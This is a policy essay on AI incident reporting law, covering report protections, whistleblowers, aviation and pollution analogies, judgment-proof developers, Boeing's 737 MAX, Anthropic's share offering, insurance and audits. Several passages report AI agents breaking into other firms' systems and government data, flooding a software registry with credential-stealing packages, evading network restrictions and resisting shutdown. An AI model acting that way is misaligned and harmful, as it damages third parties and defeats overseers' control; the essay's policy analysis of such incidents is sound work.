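Whistleblower protection could lead a company that fears leaks to let fewer employees see its incident logs. That would lower the chance of exposure that the protection had raised, and make the cause of an incident harder to find.

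A company gains little by staying silent about an incident when the other party is certain to disclose it. In October 2026, AI agents being tested by Trajectory Labs, an evaluation firm, attacked the website of Epoch AI, a research organisation. Both organisations later published detailed accounts on the same day, though no regulator required it. In *Incident reports as the practical AI regulator*, Neely (2026) thinks each was candid because it knew the other would publish, though he concedes that both also had reputations to protect.

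Other incidents remained unknown to the public for longer. After the Hugging Face attack became public, developers found similar incidents at other firms that were previously undiscovered or undisclosed, according to Matias and Zhang's *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (2026). OpenAI did not tell the EU's AI Office about a May 2026 incident, according to LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*. Its agents had flooded a public registry of Ruby software with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials. OpenAI may not have been deliberately hiding the incident, since it is unclear whether EU law required a report.

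Few countries penalise companies for failing to report incidents. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026), which does not cover the United States or China, found only three provisions that set both a deadline for reporting serious incidents and a consequence for failing to report. Two of the three came from the EU.

### What the AI laws and bills protect

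Moran's bill in the U.S. House would bar anyone from using a report as evidence against the developer that filed it in a civil, criminal or administrative case, or from obtaining it through discovery, the stage of a lawsuit in which each side must hand over relevant documents. The same protection would cover anything the developer created solely to prepare the report. Federal, state and local governments also could not use the information to regulate the developer or bring an enforcement action against it. The bill seems to borrow from CIRCIA, the 2022 law on cyberattacks, which protects reports similarly.

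The bill has three exceptions:

- Agencies may use the information to respond to or prevent a risk to national security or public safety.
- The Secretary of Commerce may use a report to enforce the reporting duty itself, for example by fining a developer whose report was late.
- Anyone responsible for the incident remains liable if others can prove it with information they obtained independently of the report.

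In the example, the software company could sue using its own server records. It could presumably also demand the developer's ordinary logs, because the developer did not create them just to write the report. But it could not see the document that explains which logs matter.

It may be hard to decide which evidence counts as independent of the report. A federal prosecutor might read in a report that the developer had switched off a monitoring tool, then demand the tool's records. The records existed before the report, but the prosecutor would not have known to ask for them. A related problem ended the case against Oliver North, a White House aide in the Iran-Contra affair who had testified to Congress under immunity. In 1990 a federal appeals court set aside his convictions because his protected testimony might have influenced witnesses at his trial. A developer could similarly make prosecutors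 show where each piece of evidence came from.

The ban on using reports "to regulate" a developer could also hinder prevention. If five reports revealed the same weakness in test environments, a regulator would want to require safer environments. The public safety exception probably allows this, but a developer could argue in court that it doesn't.

The California, New York and Illinois laws exempt incident reports from public-records requests but do not appear to bar their use in court. In California, a report can reach the attorney general, who enforces SB 53. The attorney general and the Office of Emergency Services may share reports with the governor, the legislature, the federal government and appropriate state agencies. According to LawAI, they may not share them with other developers exposed to the same failure, and the public receives only aggregated information once a year.

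SB 53 does not make an incident a violation by itself. A report would help the attorney general most if it showed that the company had ignored its own framework or had lied about the model beforehand.

This secrecy is in some tension with the findings in the California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025), which describe "public-facing information sharing" as a key way to increase transparency. The public learns little from an annual total, but a more detailed account might not stay anonymous. There are so few frontier developers that a sentence about agents attacking a company that hosts AI models could identify the developer responsible.

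The FRONTIER Act would let state attorneys general receive reports. Because the bill leaves states free to enforce their general laws, a single report might lead to consumer-protection inquiries in several states. That gives a developer another reason to word its report cautiously, but states could also act if federal officials chose not to.

Under the EU's Code of Practice, a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. LawAI explains that reporting an incident does not in itself lead to a fine or liability. This protection is weaker than Moran's rule, since the Commission could presumably still investigate the facts in the report.

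### Why a company cannot refuse to incriminate itself

The Fifth Amendment protects people from having to give evidence against themselves in a criminal case. The Supreme Court held in *Hale v. Henkel* (1906) that companies have no such privilege. It reasoned that a state which grants a company its legal powers must be able to check whether the company has abused them. An American developer therefore cannot refuse to file an incident report on the ground that the report would help convict it. In *Braswell* (1988), the Court held that an employee who keeps a company's records must hand them over even if they incriminate him, although prosecutors may not tell the jury that he produced them.

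EU law gives companies slightly more protection. Since the *Orkem* judgment of 1989, the Commission cannot make a company give answers that amount to admitting an infringement, but the company still has to supply facts and documents.

Unlike the company, an individual who has to sign a report may be able to refuse to give an account that could help convict her of a crime. A head of security might have this option if she had told her staff to ignore warnings about an AI agent that later broke into a hospital's network. She could not lie in the report, because the privilege against self-incrimination protects only silence.

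If a chief executive refused to sign a report because it might incriminate her, the company would still have to file it. In *Kordel* (1970), the Supreme Court held that a company must appoint someone who can answer without incriminating himself. A reporting law should therefore let the company choose another signer. Requiring the chief executive to sign every report could create a constitutional dispute in the few cases where she was personally at fault.

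Reporting duties that apply to a whole activity usually survive self-incrimination challenges. In *California v. Byers* (1971), the Supreme Court upheld a law requiring drivers involved in an accident to stop and give their names, partly because the law was aimed at drivers in general rather than people suspected of crimes. A reporting duty on all frontier developers looks similar, although an incident report requires much more information than a name.

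Moran's use restriction protects only the developer that submitted the report. Read literally, the restriction would let a prosecutor use the report against the officer who signed it or an engineer named in it. The people who know most about an incident would then have a personal reason to keep the report vague, even if the company faced little risk.

That risk grows if governments treat careless development as a crime. In the United States, LawAI thinks the main federal hacking statute arguably applies to developers whose agents break into other companies' systems, although courts would have to resolve difficult questions about intent. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent gained access to data from the Australian government agency Services Australia and three other systems. OpenAI learned of this in August but told the government only in mid-September, according to UA.News' *Australia to consider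 mandatory reporting of AI incidents*, which relays a report in The Guardian. An official review then recommended that Australia consider both a duty to report such incidents and an offence of failing to take reasonable measures to prevent harm. If Australia adopted both, a developer's report could contain most of the evidence for prosecuting that developer.

### Employees who report what the company does not

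A company has more reason to report an incident if it expects an employee to reveal it anyway. Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales (2010) studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies and found that employees exposed about 17 percent of them, compared with 10 percent for auditors and 7 percent for the SEC. Employees exposed 41 percent of the cases in health care, where people who expose fraud against the government can collect part of the money it recovers, and 14 percent in other industries. Of the employees whose names became known, 82 percent said their employer had fired them, pushed them out or significantly changed their duties.

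SB 53 forbids retaliation against whistleblowers but doesn't offer them a reward. It covers employees whose work involves assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They are protected if they have reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the law or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger resulting from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also give these employees an anonymous way to raise concerns inside the company.

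A network engineer who happened to notice an agent attacking another company might fall outside this group. Even a member of the safety team might have had trouble using SB 53 to expose the Hugging Face attack, because the state reads the law as allowing silence about such an attack. The employee might have relied instead on California's general labour law, which protects people who report what they reasonably believe to be a violation of any law, including hacking laws.

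*Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier-AI frameworks by the Washington think tank CSIS, found that most of them protect whistleblowers. Moran's bill does not, and neither does New York's RAISE Act. This is a serious gap in Moran's bill because it restricts the use of a report against the company that files it. A developer is therefore liable only where there is independent evidence, and employees are among the people most likely to have some.

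According to the LessWrong post *congress moves at tech pace the frontier act*, an earlier federal draft, the Great American AI Act, would have covered the whole AI industry and given employees rights they could not sign away. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, sees signs of possible supermajorities in the next Congress for whistleblower protection and for mandatory incident reports to Congress. Supporters might need them to override a presidential veto, which takes 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House.

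### Immunity for pilots

In December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Dulles airport, near Washington, descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had narrowly avoided the same accident. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a reporting programme the next year, but pilots were reluctant to confess mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences. In 1976 NASA, which has no power over pilots, began collecting the reports instead.

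Pilots, air-traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew can send reports to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System. Analysts may phone the reporter with questions. They then remove names and other identifying details, send urgent warnings to the industry and put many of the reports in a public database. Reports of accidents and crimes are not protected, and NASA passes them to the authorities with the names included.

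The FAA may not use the protected reports to punish anyone. If it learns of a violation from another source, it can still investigate and record it, but it will not fine the reporter or suspend her licence if she meets these conditions:

- she filed the report within ten days;
- the violation was inadvertent;
- it did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence;
- the FAA has not found her in violation during the previous five years.

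NASA has received more than two million reports and says it has never revealed a reporter's identity. The number of reports shows that people trust the system, but it doesn't show how many they would have filed without immunity or how many accidents the reports prevented.

In 2001 Denmark changed its law so that air-traffic controllers could be punished for failing to report an incident but, in most cases, not for the incident they reported. Peter Nørbjerg, of the Danish air-traffic company Naviair, wrote that controllers filed 980 reports in the first year, up from 15 the year before. The law introduced immunity, confidentiality and a penalty for not reporting at the same time, so nobody can tell how much each contributed to the increase. The EU later adopted a similar combination for all of aviation, with a 72-hour deadline and no protection for wilful misconduct or serious disregard of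 an obvious risk.

Aviation is an imperfect guide to AI because its rules mainly protect individuals. A pilot has little to gain from hiding a confusing approach to an airport, and she could die if nobody fixes it. Moran's bill would protect a company that might profit from the practice that caused the incident. NASA can also keep a pilot anonymous among hundreds of thousands of others, but a regulator could not do the same for one of a dozen AI developers.

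### Companies that disclosed their own pollution

The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) offers protection to companies, so its experience is closer to what an AI law would involve. Under its Audit Policy, a company that finds a violation through a systematic audit can avoid the part of the fine based on how serious the violation was. It generally has to disclose the violation within 21 days and correct it within 60. If the company meets the other conditions but did not find the violation through a systematic audit, the EPA reduces that part of the fine by 75 percent. In either case, the EPA can still take back whatever the company saved by breaking the law.

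Jodi Short and Michael Toffel studied which facilities used this policy in *Coerced Confessions* (2008). Facilities were more likely to disclose violations if regulators had recently inspected them or taken other enforcement measures against them, or if they had immunity from prosecution for what they disclosed. Protection and the fear of discovery both seem to matter, as in the numerical example.

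In *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (2011), Toffel and Short compared facilities that had disclosed violations with similar ones that had not, to test whether disclosure was a sign that a company was policing itself well. Those that disclosed went on to comply better and improve their environmental performance, and regulators inspected them less. This suggests that regulators were right to trust these companies somewhat more. It doesn't show that disclosing caused the improvement, because managers who had already decided to improve may have been the most willing to disclose.

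However, Alexander Pfaff and Chris Sanchirico (2004) compared the violations companies disclosed under the policy with those the EPA found itself. The disclosed violations were typically minor and more often concerned paperwork than emissions. An AI regulator that offered similar protection might receive many reports of agents opening forbidden files but few of agents breaking into another company's systems.

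### What protection can conceal

A company can also use disclosure to protect itself while a violation continues. Under one FAA programme, the agency normally waives the fine if an airline stops a violation at once and reports it before the agency finds it. In March 2007 Southwest Airlines used the programme to disclose that it had flown 46 aircraft without required inspections for cracks. With an FAA supervisor's knowledge, Southwest then flew the aircraft another 1,451 times before inspecting them, and six had cracks. Two FAA inspectors took the matter to Congress, and in 2009 Southwest agreed to pay $7.5 million.

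A GovAI brief by Zaheed Kara recommends piloting safe harbours, which protect companies that meet set conditions, to encourage early and candid reports. It also calls for independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near-misses. Developers would have to plan how to fix the failures, and someone would check that they had fixed them. In the Southwest case, such a check could have caught the extra flights. A pilot makes sense because the evidence from aviation and pollution control is indirect, and a legislature could end the pilot if it produced only trivial reports.

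The case for protection is strongest for near-misses, because usually no victim needs the report as evidence. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) suggests offering firms that disclose near-misses liability protection or regulatory credit for good faith. For the EU, LawAI proposes that the AI Office treat providers that report all their incidents as acting in good faith, and monitor them instead of punishing them. This would leave victims' rights intact, but the Office would need a way to find incidents that a provider left out.

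When an incident does have a victim, keeping the report secret can harm the victim more than barring its use in court. Under Moran's bill, the software company in the example might never hear of the break-in, because the developer would not have to notify the company and the report would be exempt from public-records laws. The company's right to sue on independent evidence would be of little use if it did not know to look for any. A legislature could fix this by protecting a report only if the developer promptly notifies every victim it can identify.

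An AI law could also protect a developer's analysis without protecting the facts. American courts admit factual reports from air-crash investigators as evidence in lawsuits for damages, but exclude the National Transportation Safety Board's conclusions about the probable cause. An AI law could let victims use the times, the logs and the list of affected systems, but exclude the engineers' opinions about what they should have done differently. Engineers would probably write that part of the report most cautiously if they expected a plaintiff's lawyer to read it.

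A developer could send its competitors a confidential technical warning about a flaw and separately give the regulator a fuller report that remained usable in court. The Frontier Model Forum (2026), an industry body, argues that information sharing and incident reporting serve different purposes, and that treating them as the same thing produces mechanisms poorly suited to either.

Moran's bill protects a report no matter when the developer files it. A developer that learned a newspaper was about to expose an incident could file that afternoon and keep the report, and anything written solely to prepare it, out of court. The EPA generally refuses to reduce a fine if the company discloses the violation only after an investigation has begun or someone else has reported it. An AI law could withhold protection in the same circumstances, but a late report would still have to count towards the reporting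 duty, because officials need the information even when the company deserves no credit for providing it.

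## When the developer's survival depends on what it certifies

An AI developer may be unable to pay the penalties it faces or to stay in business if it tells the truth, though deterrence calculations usually assume it can do both. A young laboratory could owe more in damages than it owns, and reporting a test result honestly could stop the launch or share offering it needs to survive.

### How exposure to loss encourages care

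A company is judgment-proof if it cannot pay the full penalty or damages it owes. Shavell (1986) showed in *The Judgment Proof Problem* how this weakens the incentive to be careful. Someone with $30,000 treats a liability of $100,000 like one of $30,000, because they would lose everything either way.

In his model, a company can spend money or effort on precautions that make an accident less likely. The best amount for society is the one that minimises

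x + p(x) × L

where x is the cost of the precautions, p(x) is the chance of an accident given those precautions, and L is the harm. A company with assets A can't pay more than A. If A is smaller than L, the company acts roughly as if the harm were only A, and takes too little care.

Suppose $20 million of extra testing would cut the chance that a new model causes a $2 billion disaster from 3 percent to 1 percent. The testing prevents $40 million of expected harm, so it is worth doing. A developer with $5 billion would run the tests, because it would have to pay for the whole disaster. A developer with $800 million can lose no more than that, so the tests would save it only 2 percent of $800 million, or $16 million, and it would skip them.

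That calculation assumes strict liability, under which the developer pays for a disaster however careful it was. Under a negligence rule, it pays only if it failed to take reasonable care. If a court would accept the extra tests as reasonable care, the $800 million developer can avoid liability by running them. That saves it 3 percent of $800 million, or $24 million, so the tests are worth their cost. A developer with only $500 million would skip them under either rule.

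The good-faith exception in the state AI laws works somewhat like a negligence rule, because a developer that reasonably checked its claim owes nothing if the claim turns out to be false. This may encourage a developer with few assets to check more than it would under a law that punished every false statement.

### When telling the truth could ruin the company

The choice changes once the company has found a defect. Suppose a developer learns a week before release that its model's safeguards don't work. Disclosing this would cost $300 million in lost sales and repairs. If the developer hides it, there is a 25 percent chance that the authorities find out. A developer that cares only about money hides the defect when

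p × min(F, A) < D

where p is the chance of discovery, D is the cost of disclosing, and min(F, A) is the penalty or the company's assets, whichever is smaller.

| Developer's assets | Penalty | Expected cost of hiding | Cost of disclosing | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | $1 billion | $250 million | $300 million | Hide |
| $1 billion | $5 billion | $250 million | $300 million | Hide |
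| $10 billion | $1 billion | $250 million | $300 million | Hide |
| $10 billion | $5 billion | $1.25 billion | $300 million | Disclose |

Raising the penalty from $1 billion to $5 billion makes the richer developer honest but has no effect on the poorer one.

Suppose disclosure would destroy the poorer developer, perhaps because its investors would withdraw if the launch failed or because the government would order it to suspend its only product. Telling the truth costs it $1 billion for certain. Hiding the defect costs it $900 million on average, even with a 90 percent chance of discovery, so it still prefers to hide. Economists call this gambling for resurrection. No fine can prevent it, because the company cannot lose more than the $1 billion it would already lose by disclosing.

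A penalty large enough to bankrupt a developer also gives it no reason to stop after one lie. If discovery of the first false certification would ruin the developer, a second one to cover it up adds no further punishment and may make discovery less likely.

### Companies close to breaching their loans

Mark DeFond and James Jiambalvo (1994) studied companies for which an honest report could be very expensive. Many business loans contain covenants, such as a promise to keep profits above a certain multiple of interest payments. If the borrower breaks one, the lender can demand immediate repayment.

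Researchers examined 94 American companies that had disclosed a breach in their annual reports and compared their accruals with normal levels, as Cohen and his co-authors later did. In the year before the breach, accruals were abnormally high, which made profits look better. The evidence for the year of the breach was weaker, and appeared only after the researchers allowed for companies that had changed managers or whose auditors doubted the company would survive.

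The study left out companies that inflated their profits enough to avoid a breach, so it may understate how common the practice was. But high accruals can also be a symptom of a failing business. A company whose customers are slow to pay will have high accruals even if its accountants are honest.

By contrast, Harry DeAngelo, Linda DeAngelo and Douglas Skinner (1994) found that 76 companies with persistent losses that had cut their dividends mostly reported unusually low accruals. Those with binding covenants differed little from the rest. Their troubles were already public, and many were renegotiating with lenders or unions, so managers had less to gain from making the companies look healthy.

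Together, the studies suggest that the temptation is strongest while a company can still hope to hide its difficulties. An AI regulator might therefore learn more by checking a developer's test records shortly before a funding round than after a failed one.

### Boeing and the 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both cases, flight-control software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down after a faulty reading from a single sensor.

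The FAA had certified the aircraft, but it relied heavily on Boeing's own staff. About 1,500 Boeing employees had authority to act on the FAA's behalf, for example by approving parts of a design. Boeing still paid them and decided their promotions.

Boeing was under pressure to compete with a more fuel-efficient Airbus, and it wanted airlines to be able to move their pilots to the MAX without expensive simulator training. It had promised Southwest Airlines a $1 million discount per aircraft if the FAA required such training. If an honest account of MCAS had led to that requirement, it could have cost Boeing $200 million on a 200-aircraft order from Southwest alone.

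House Transportation Committee staff reported in September 2020 that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly in a 2012 simulator session, and had judged the result catastrophic. Several Boeing employees authorised to act for the FAA knew of this, but the investigators found no sign that any of them had told the agency. In a 2016 internal survey, 39 percent of the authorised employees who responded said they perceived undue pressure, and 29 percent worried about the consequences of reporting it.

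In January 2021 the Justice Department charged Boeing with conspiracy to defraud the United States. Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had misled the FAA group responsible for pilot training about how widely MCAS could operate. It agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion, including a criminal fine of $243.6 million, and most of the rest went to compensate airlines. The department also charged one of the pilots, Mark Forkner, but a jury acquitted him in 2022. Prosecutors later accused Boeing of breaking the agreement, then made another deal with the company, and a judge dismissed the case in November 2025.

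Boeing also misled investors, according to the SEC. A month after the first crash, the company said publicly that the MAX was as safe as any aircraft that had ever flown. Its safety review had already found a problem with MCAS, and its engineers were redesigning the software. In 2022 Boeing paid $200 million to settle the SEC's case, and its former chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, paid $1 million. Neither admitted or denied the findings.

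Personal pressure on employees can distort a certification even at a rich company. Boeing was not close to bankruptcy when it designed the MAX, and it could pay its penalties, so the judgment-proof problem doesn't explain what happened. The crashes and the grounding of the fleet cost it over $20 billion, far more than simulator training would have. But an employee who raised concerns risked immediate trouble with a manager, while the company's much larger loss was years away and might never have come.

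In 2019 the FAA took over the final inspection of each new MAX, and it began returning some of that work to Boeing only in September 2025. In December 2020 Congress required the FAA to approve the manufacturers' employees who act on the FAA's behalf, prohibited managers from interfering with them, and required manufacturers to disclose more about safety-critical systems. An expert panel found in 2024 that Boeing's managers still had ways to retaliate against these employees, particularly through pay.

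Frontier developers' testing teams are in a similar position, except that they don't act for a regulator at all. A developer could reduce the pressure on them by not tying their bonuses to the launch date and not letting the product's managers set their pay.

### Safety statements in a share offering

Anthropic filed publicly for a share offering in October 2026 and began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) reports that Anthropic sold about 980 million shares at $83 each. Selling shares made its safety statements subject to a law much stricter than SB 53.

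Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 makes a company liable for a material misstatement or omission in the document that registers its shares, even if the mistake was honest. Directors and the executives who sign the document are also liable, unless they can show they investigated reasonably and believed it was true. American law therefore already gives executives a personal duty to investigate the safety statements in a registration document they sign, if those statements matter to investors.

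If a false safety claim in an offering of this size caused the share price to fall to $50, investors could seek up to $33 a share, or about $32 billion in total, while the state AI laws cap a first fine at $1 million.

Some investors might struggle to sue, however, because the Supreme Court held in *Slack v. Pirani* (2023) that they must have bought shares registered under the misleading document. The Tech Portal reports that Anthropic's ordinary employees could sell up to 10 percent of their holdings from the first day. Those shares presumably fall outside that registration, so someone who bought on the open market may be unable to prove that their shares were registered. Investors can also sue over later statements under other rules, but they generally have to show that the speaker knew the statement was false or was reckless about whether it was true.

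#### How AI reports could support investors' claims

The state AI laws will make such lawsuits easier by creating documents to compare with what companies tell investors. In *New State AI Laws Create Dual Misrepresentation Risk*, Pao, Brien and Quinn (2026), partners at the law firm Cooley, point out that a developer whose two accounts differ could be liable under both the AI laws and the laws against fraud. They cite a count of 16 AI-related securities class actions in 2025, up 7 percent from 2024.

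Their main example is investors' lawsuit against General Motors and Cruise over the dragged pedestrian. In March 2025 a federal judge let part of the case proceed. The judge compared what Cruise had told the public with what its reporting duties required it to disclose, and held that the differences were enough to support a claim of deliberate or reckless deception. The ruling did not establish that Cruise had defrauded anyone.

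The judge also let investors sue over Cruise's description of its technology as "Level 4", because an engineering standard defines that term, but not over "fully driverless", which they would have understood to mean that nobody sat behind the wheel.

Pao and colleagues therefore advise companies to use plain, non-technical language in public, since courts are less likely to measure such language against a definition. This advice is sensible for a client but bad for everyone else, because a developer that follows it might replace "the model scored below our threshold on all fourteen tests" with "we take safety seriously". Securities liability may therefore make public safety claims vaguer unless a separate law requires precise ones.

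A new Connecticut law, SB 5, could make it harder for executives to claim ignorance. Large frontier developers must give their officers and directors a quarterly summary of anonymous internal reports about catastrophic risk. If a chief executive then reassured investors about a danger described in that summary, they could use the summary in a lawsuit as evidence of what she knew. The use restriction in Rep. Moran's bill would keep incident reports out of such lawsuits.

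#### Anthropic's statements

Investors who want to claim that Anthropic hid the dangers of AI will have to account for its IPO filing, which devotes 93 pages to risks. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that the risks include models that resist being shut down and "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". A warning can still mislead if it describes something that has already happened as only a possibility, as a federal appeals court held in a 2023 case against Facebook. Anthropic avoided this problem in at least one passage, where it disclosed that models had already been seen getting around network restrictions, according to Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic's IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures*.

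Anthropic's promises could cause more difficulty. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* reports that on the day of the listing, chief executive Dario Amodei said the company would pace its training and releases, "taking as long as is necessary to have confidence that they are safe". Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy promises less than that, and the blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing to mean that Anthropic will not slow frontier AI development on its own.

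These statements are compatible if Anthropic intends to do more than its policy requires. But if it released a model that its own testers thought unsafe, investors could cite the promise it made on the day it listed. Anthropic might answer that the promise was too general to sue over, and courts often accept that defence.

The day before the listing, a group including the Nobel-winning economist Oliver Hart accused Anthropic of using its reputation for safety to win investors' confidence while retreating from earlier commitments, according to Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company*. One of their complaints was that Anthropic had dropped its commitment to pause, but the company had announced that change publicly, so an investor could hardly claim it had been concealed.

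Frank statements about danger carry their own legal risk. On 12 November four non-profit groups (Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and The Alliance for Secure AI) sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business to block the companies' development of AI models. CBS News' *Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers can't control their own tech* reports that the groups rely partly on executives' own warnings. Their *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) also cites incidents such as the false tip to the Philadelphia police, which Anthropic itself disclosed. The suit may well fail, but the kind of court order the groups seek could damage a developer far more than a fine.

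### Whether the truth could ruin a leading developer

Anthropic had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, before it received the money from the offering. It could easily pay any fine under the current AI laws, which cap fines far below its assets. A short delay to one model would also be unlikely to bankrupt it.

A long delay might be more dangerous. The Tech Portal puts Anthropic's purchase and lease commitments, mostly for computing power, at about $895 billion, or roughly 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* puts them at no less than $417 billion, excluding contracts that are cancellable or only planned. It also reports that models less than six months old produced more than 80 percent of the latest quarter's revenue. If regulators kept Anthropic's new models off the market for a year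 while competitors released theirs, Anthropic could lose much of its income and still owe its suppliers.

Amodei argued that the offering strengthened the company's resolve to do the right thing by improving its finances. Shavell's model supports part of this argument, since a company with more assets has more to lose and can better afford to wait. A smaller developer that needs its next model to succeed so it can raise more money is probably more tempted to hide a defect.

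No developer could pay the damages from a true catastrophe. David Cutler and Lawrence Summers estimated in 2020 that Covid-19 would cost the United States about $16 trillion. Anthropic's market value on its first day of trading was around $2 trillion, and it would lose much of that if one of its models helped cause a pandemic.

### Personal liability for signers

The threat of prison can deter an executive even when the company has no assets left to lose, because a prison sentence doesn't depend on the company's assets. But an executive who owns much of the company may lose a fortune by telling the truth.

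Suppose the chief executive from the earlier example, for whom a one-in-four chance of prison has an expected cost of $5 million, also owns shares worth $500 million. The shares would lose half their value if she disclosed a defect and all of it if the authorities caught her lying. The risk to her shares adds $125 million to the expected cost of lying, for a total of $130 million, but telling the truth would cost her $250 million for certain.

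A larger personal fine would have limited effect if someone else paid it. In 2021, insurers agreed to pay $237.5 million to settle claims that Boeing's directors had neglected safety. Muilenburg's $1 million penalty was also small compared with the roughly $62 million in stock and pension benefits he had left the company with.

The main objection to harsher personal liability is that it could drive away the people best qualified to sign. A careful head of testing might refuse a job that carried a risk of prison, and someone less careful or more desperate for the salary might take it. Legislators could reduce this problem by punishing only knowing falsehoods about specific facts. They could also require executives to wait several years before selling their shares, so they could not profit from a lie before anyone discovered it.

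### Compulsory insurance

A company with few assets has little reason to buy liability insurance voluntarily. In Shavell's example, someone with $30,000 who insures against a $100,000 liability spends 70% of the premium on losses they would never have had to pay. A legislature could require developers to insure, so that they paid for the full expected harm through their premiums.

This would work well for the developer with $800 million if its insurer could check whether it ran the extra tests. A fair premium for $2 billion of cover would be $60 million without the tests and $20 million with them. The developer would run the tests because they would cost $20 million and save it $40 million in premiums.

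If the insurer could not tell whether the developer had run its tests, it would charge the same premium either way. The developer would then have even less reason to test than it would without insurance, because the insurer would pay for the disaster. Shavell (2005) makes this objection in *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance*, and adds that financial requirements can keep companies with low assets out of an activity even when it would be worthwhile.

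Insurers don't yet seem confident that they can judge AI risks. According to Bloomberg Law, they had filed 2,369 exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies by mid-2026. Some AI policies cover only a listed model used for its declared purpose, and others exclude systems whose workings the customer can't explain, which could rule out most frontier models. Sellers (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* that insurance did not fully cover even Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement. In its IPO filing, Anthropic told investors that the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophe.

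Nuclear power offers a partial solution. American reactor operators must buy $500 million of insurance for each site. If an accident exceeds that, all of them contribute to a shared fund, which brings the total to about $16 billion. This gives each operator a reason to worry about the others' safety. AI developers already have some reason to do the same, because a serious incident at any frontier developer could bring sweeping regulation, as Anthropic has warned investors. But a dozen developers could not build a fund large enough to cover a pandemic, and insurance generally does not cover lies.

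### Money held in escrow

Escrow means an independent party holds money until agreed conditions are met. A developer might deposit $300 million before releasing a model and get the money back after two years, unless a court found that the developer had lied in its certification.

The deposit prevents a company from spending or pledging the money it would need to pay a penalty. If the $1 billion developer had promised $900 million to chip suppliers, a fine might recover only $100 million, and the expected cost of hiding a defect would be $25 million. With $300 million in escrow, the expected cost would rise to at least $75 million, which is still much less than the $300 million cost of disclosure.

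A deposit would have to exceed $1.2 billion to change the decision, and this developer doesn't have that much. It could ask an outside guarantor to provide the money, and the guarantor would want to inspect the model first. Developers that found no guarantor could not release their models, which would favour the largest companies. Escrow also takes cash from a struggling developer just when it is most tempted to gamble.

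American coal companies must guarantee the cost of restoring the land they mine, but some states relax this rule by letting large companies rely on their own financial strength instead of setting money aside. Alpha Natural Resources, Arch Coal and Peabody Energy together had more than $2 billion of these unsecured guarantees when they went bankrupt in 2015 and 2016. An AI law should require cash or a third party's guarantee, because a developer is least likely to be able to keep its own promise to pay after its model has failed.

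### Leniency for early disclosure

Leniency works even for a company that can't pay a larger fine, because it makes disclosure cheaper. If leniency cut the $1 billion developer's cost of disclosure from $300 million to $200 million, disclosure would cost less than the $250 million expected cost of hiding. Raising the chance of discovery from 25 to 35 percent would also make disclosure cheaper than hiding.

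American cartel law provides some evidence that leniency can lead companies to reveal secrets. In 1993 the Justice Department began guaranteeing immunity to the first cartel member to confess before an investigation started. Applications rose from about one a year to more than one a month. However, each cartel member fears that another will confess first, while a developer that discovers a flaw in its own model may have no such rival. Its employees could create similar pressure if the law protected and rewarded them for coming forward.

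A more basic objection for AI is that leniency can remove only a small part of a developer's loss from disclosure if most of that loss comes from the blocked launch. A regulator can waive a fine, but it should not let a developer release a dangerous model as a reward for honesty. Waiving too much could also make developers less careful, since they would expect little punishment if they confessed whenever their safeguards failed.

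A regulator could still help an honest developer survive. It might let the company keep selling its older models, approve a limited release to vetted customers, or promise a quick decision once the company had fixed the defect. It could also keep the defect confidential for a few weeks while engineers worked on it. But a developer in the middle of a share offering would still have to tell investors about a material defect or postpone the offering.

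## When an outside auditor signs

An outside auditor has less reason than a developer to hide a defect. If an honest report stops a launch, the developer may lose billions of dollars, while the auditor loses at most a client. Losing that client may still matter a great deal, because the developer usually chooses and pays the auditor. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) argues that outsiders are right to distrust companies "checking their own homework" and calls for urgent work on ways to pay auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they judge.

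A compliance audit checks whether a developer followed its own rules, while an adequacy assessment evaluates whether those rules are good enough. Suppose a developer's framework lets it release any model that scores below 50 percent on a biology test, and a new model scores 48 percent. A compliance auditor would confirm that the company followed its framework, but an adequacy assessor might conclude that the threshold should have been 30 percent.

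### What the laws and the federal bill require

Illinois is the first state to require independent audits of frontier developers, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). From 1 January 2028, a large developer must hire a third party every year to audit its compliance with the Act's rules on frameworks and transparency. The auditor must have experience working with experts in frontier-model safety. Neither company may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee may not depend on the result.

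The developer must show the auditor everything reasonably necessary for the audit, including the unredacted versions of published documents. It may impose security rules, such as a ban on copying documents or taking notes. The auditor then reports whether the company "substantially complied", describes any material deviations and conflicts of interest, and explains its methods. The lead auditor signs to certify the results. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. The National Law Review notes that state officials also receive a redacted copy.

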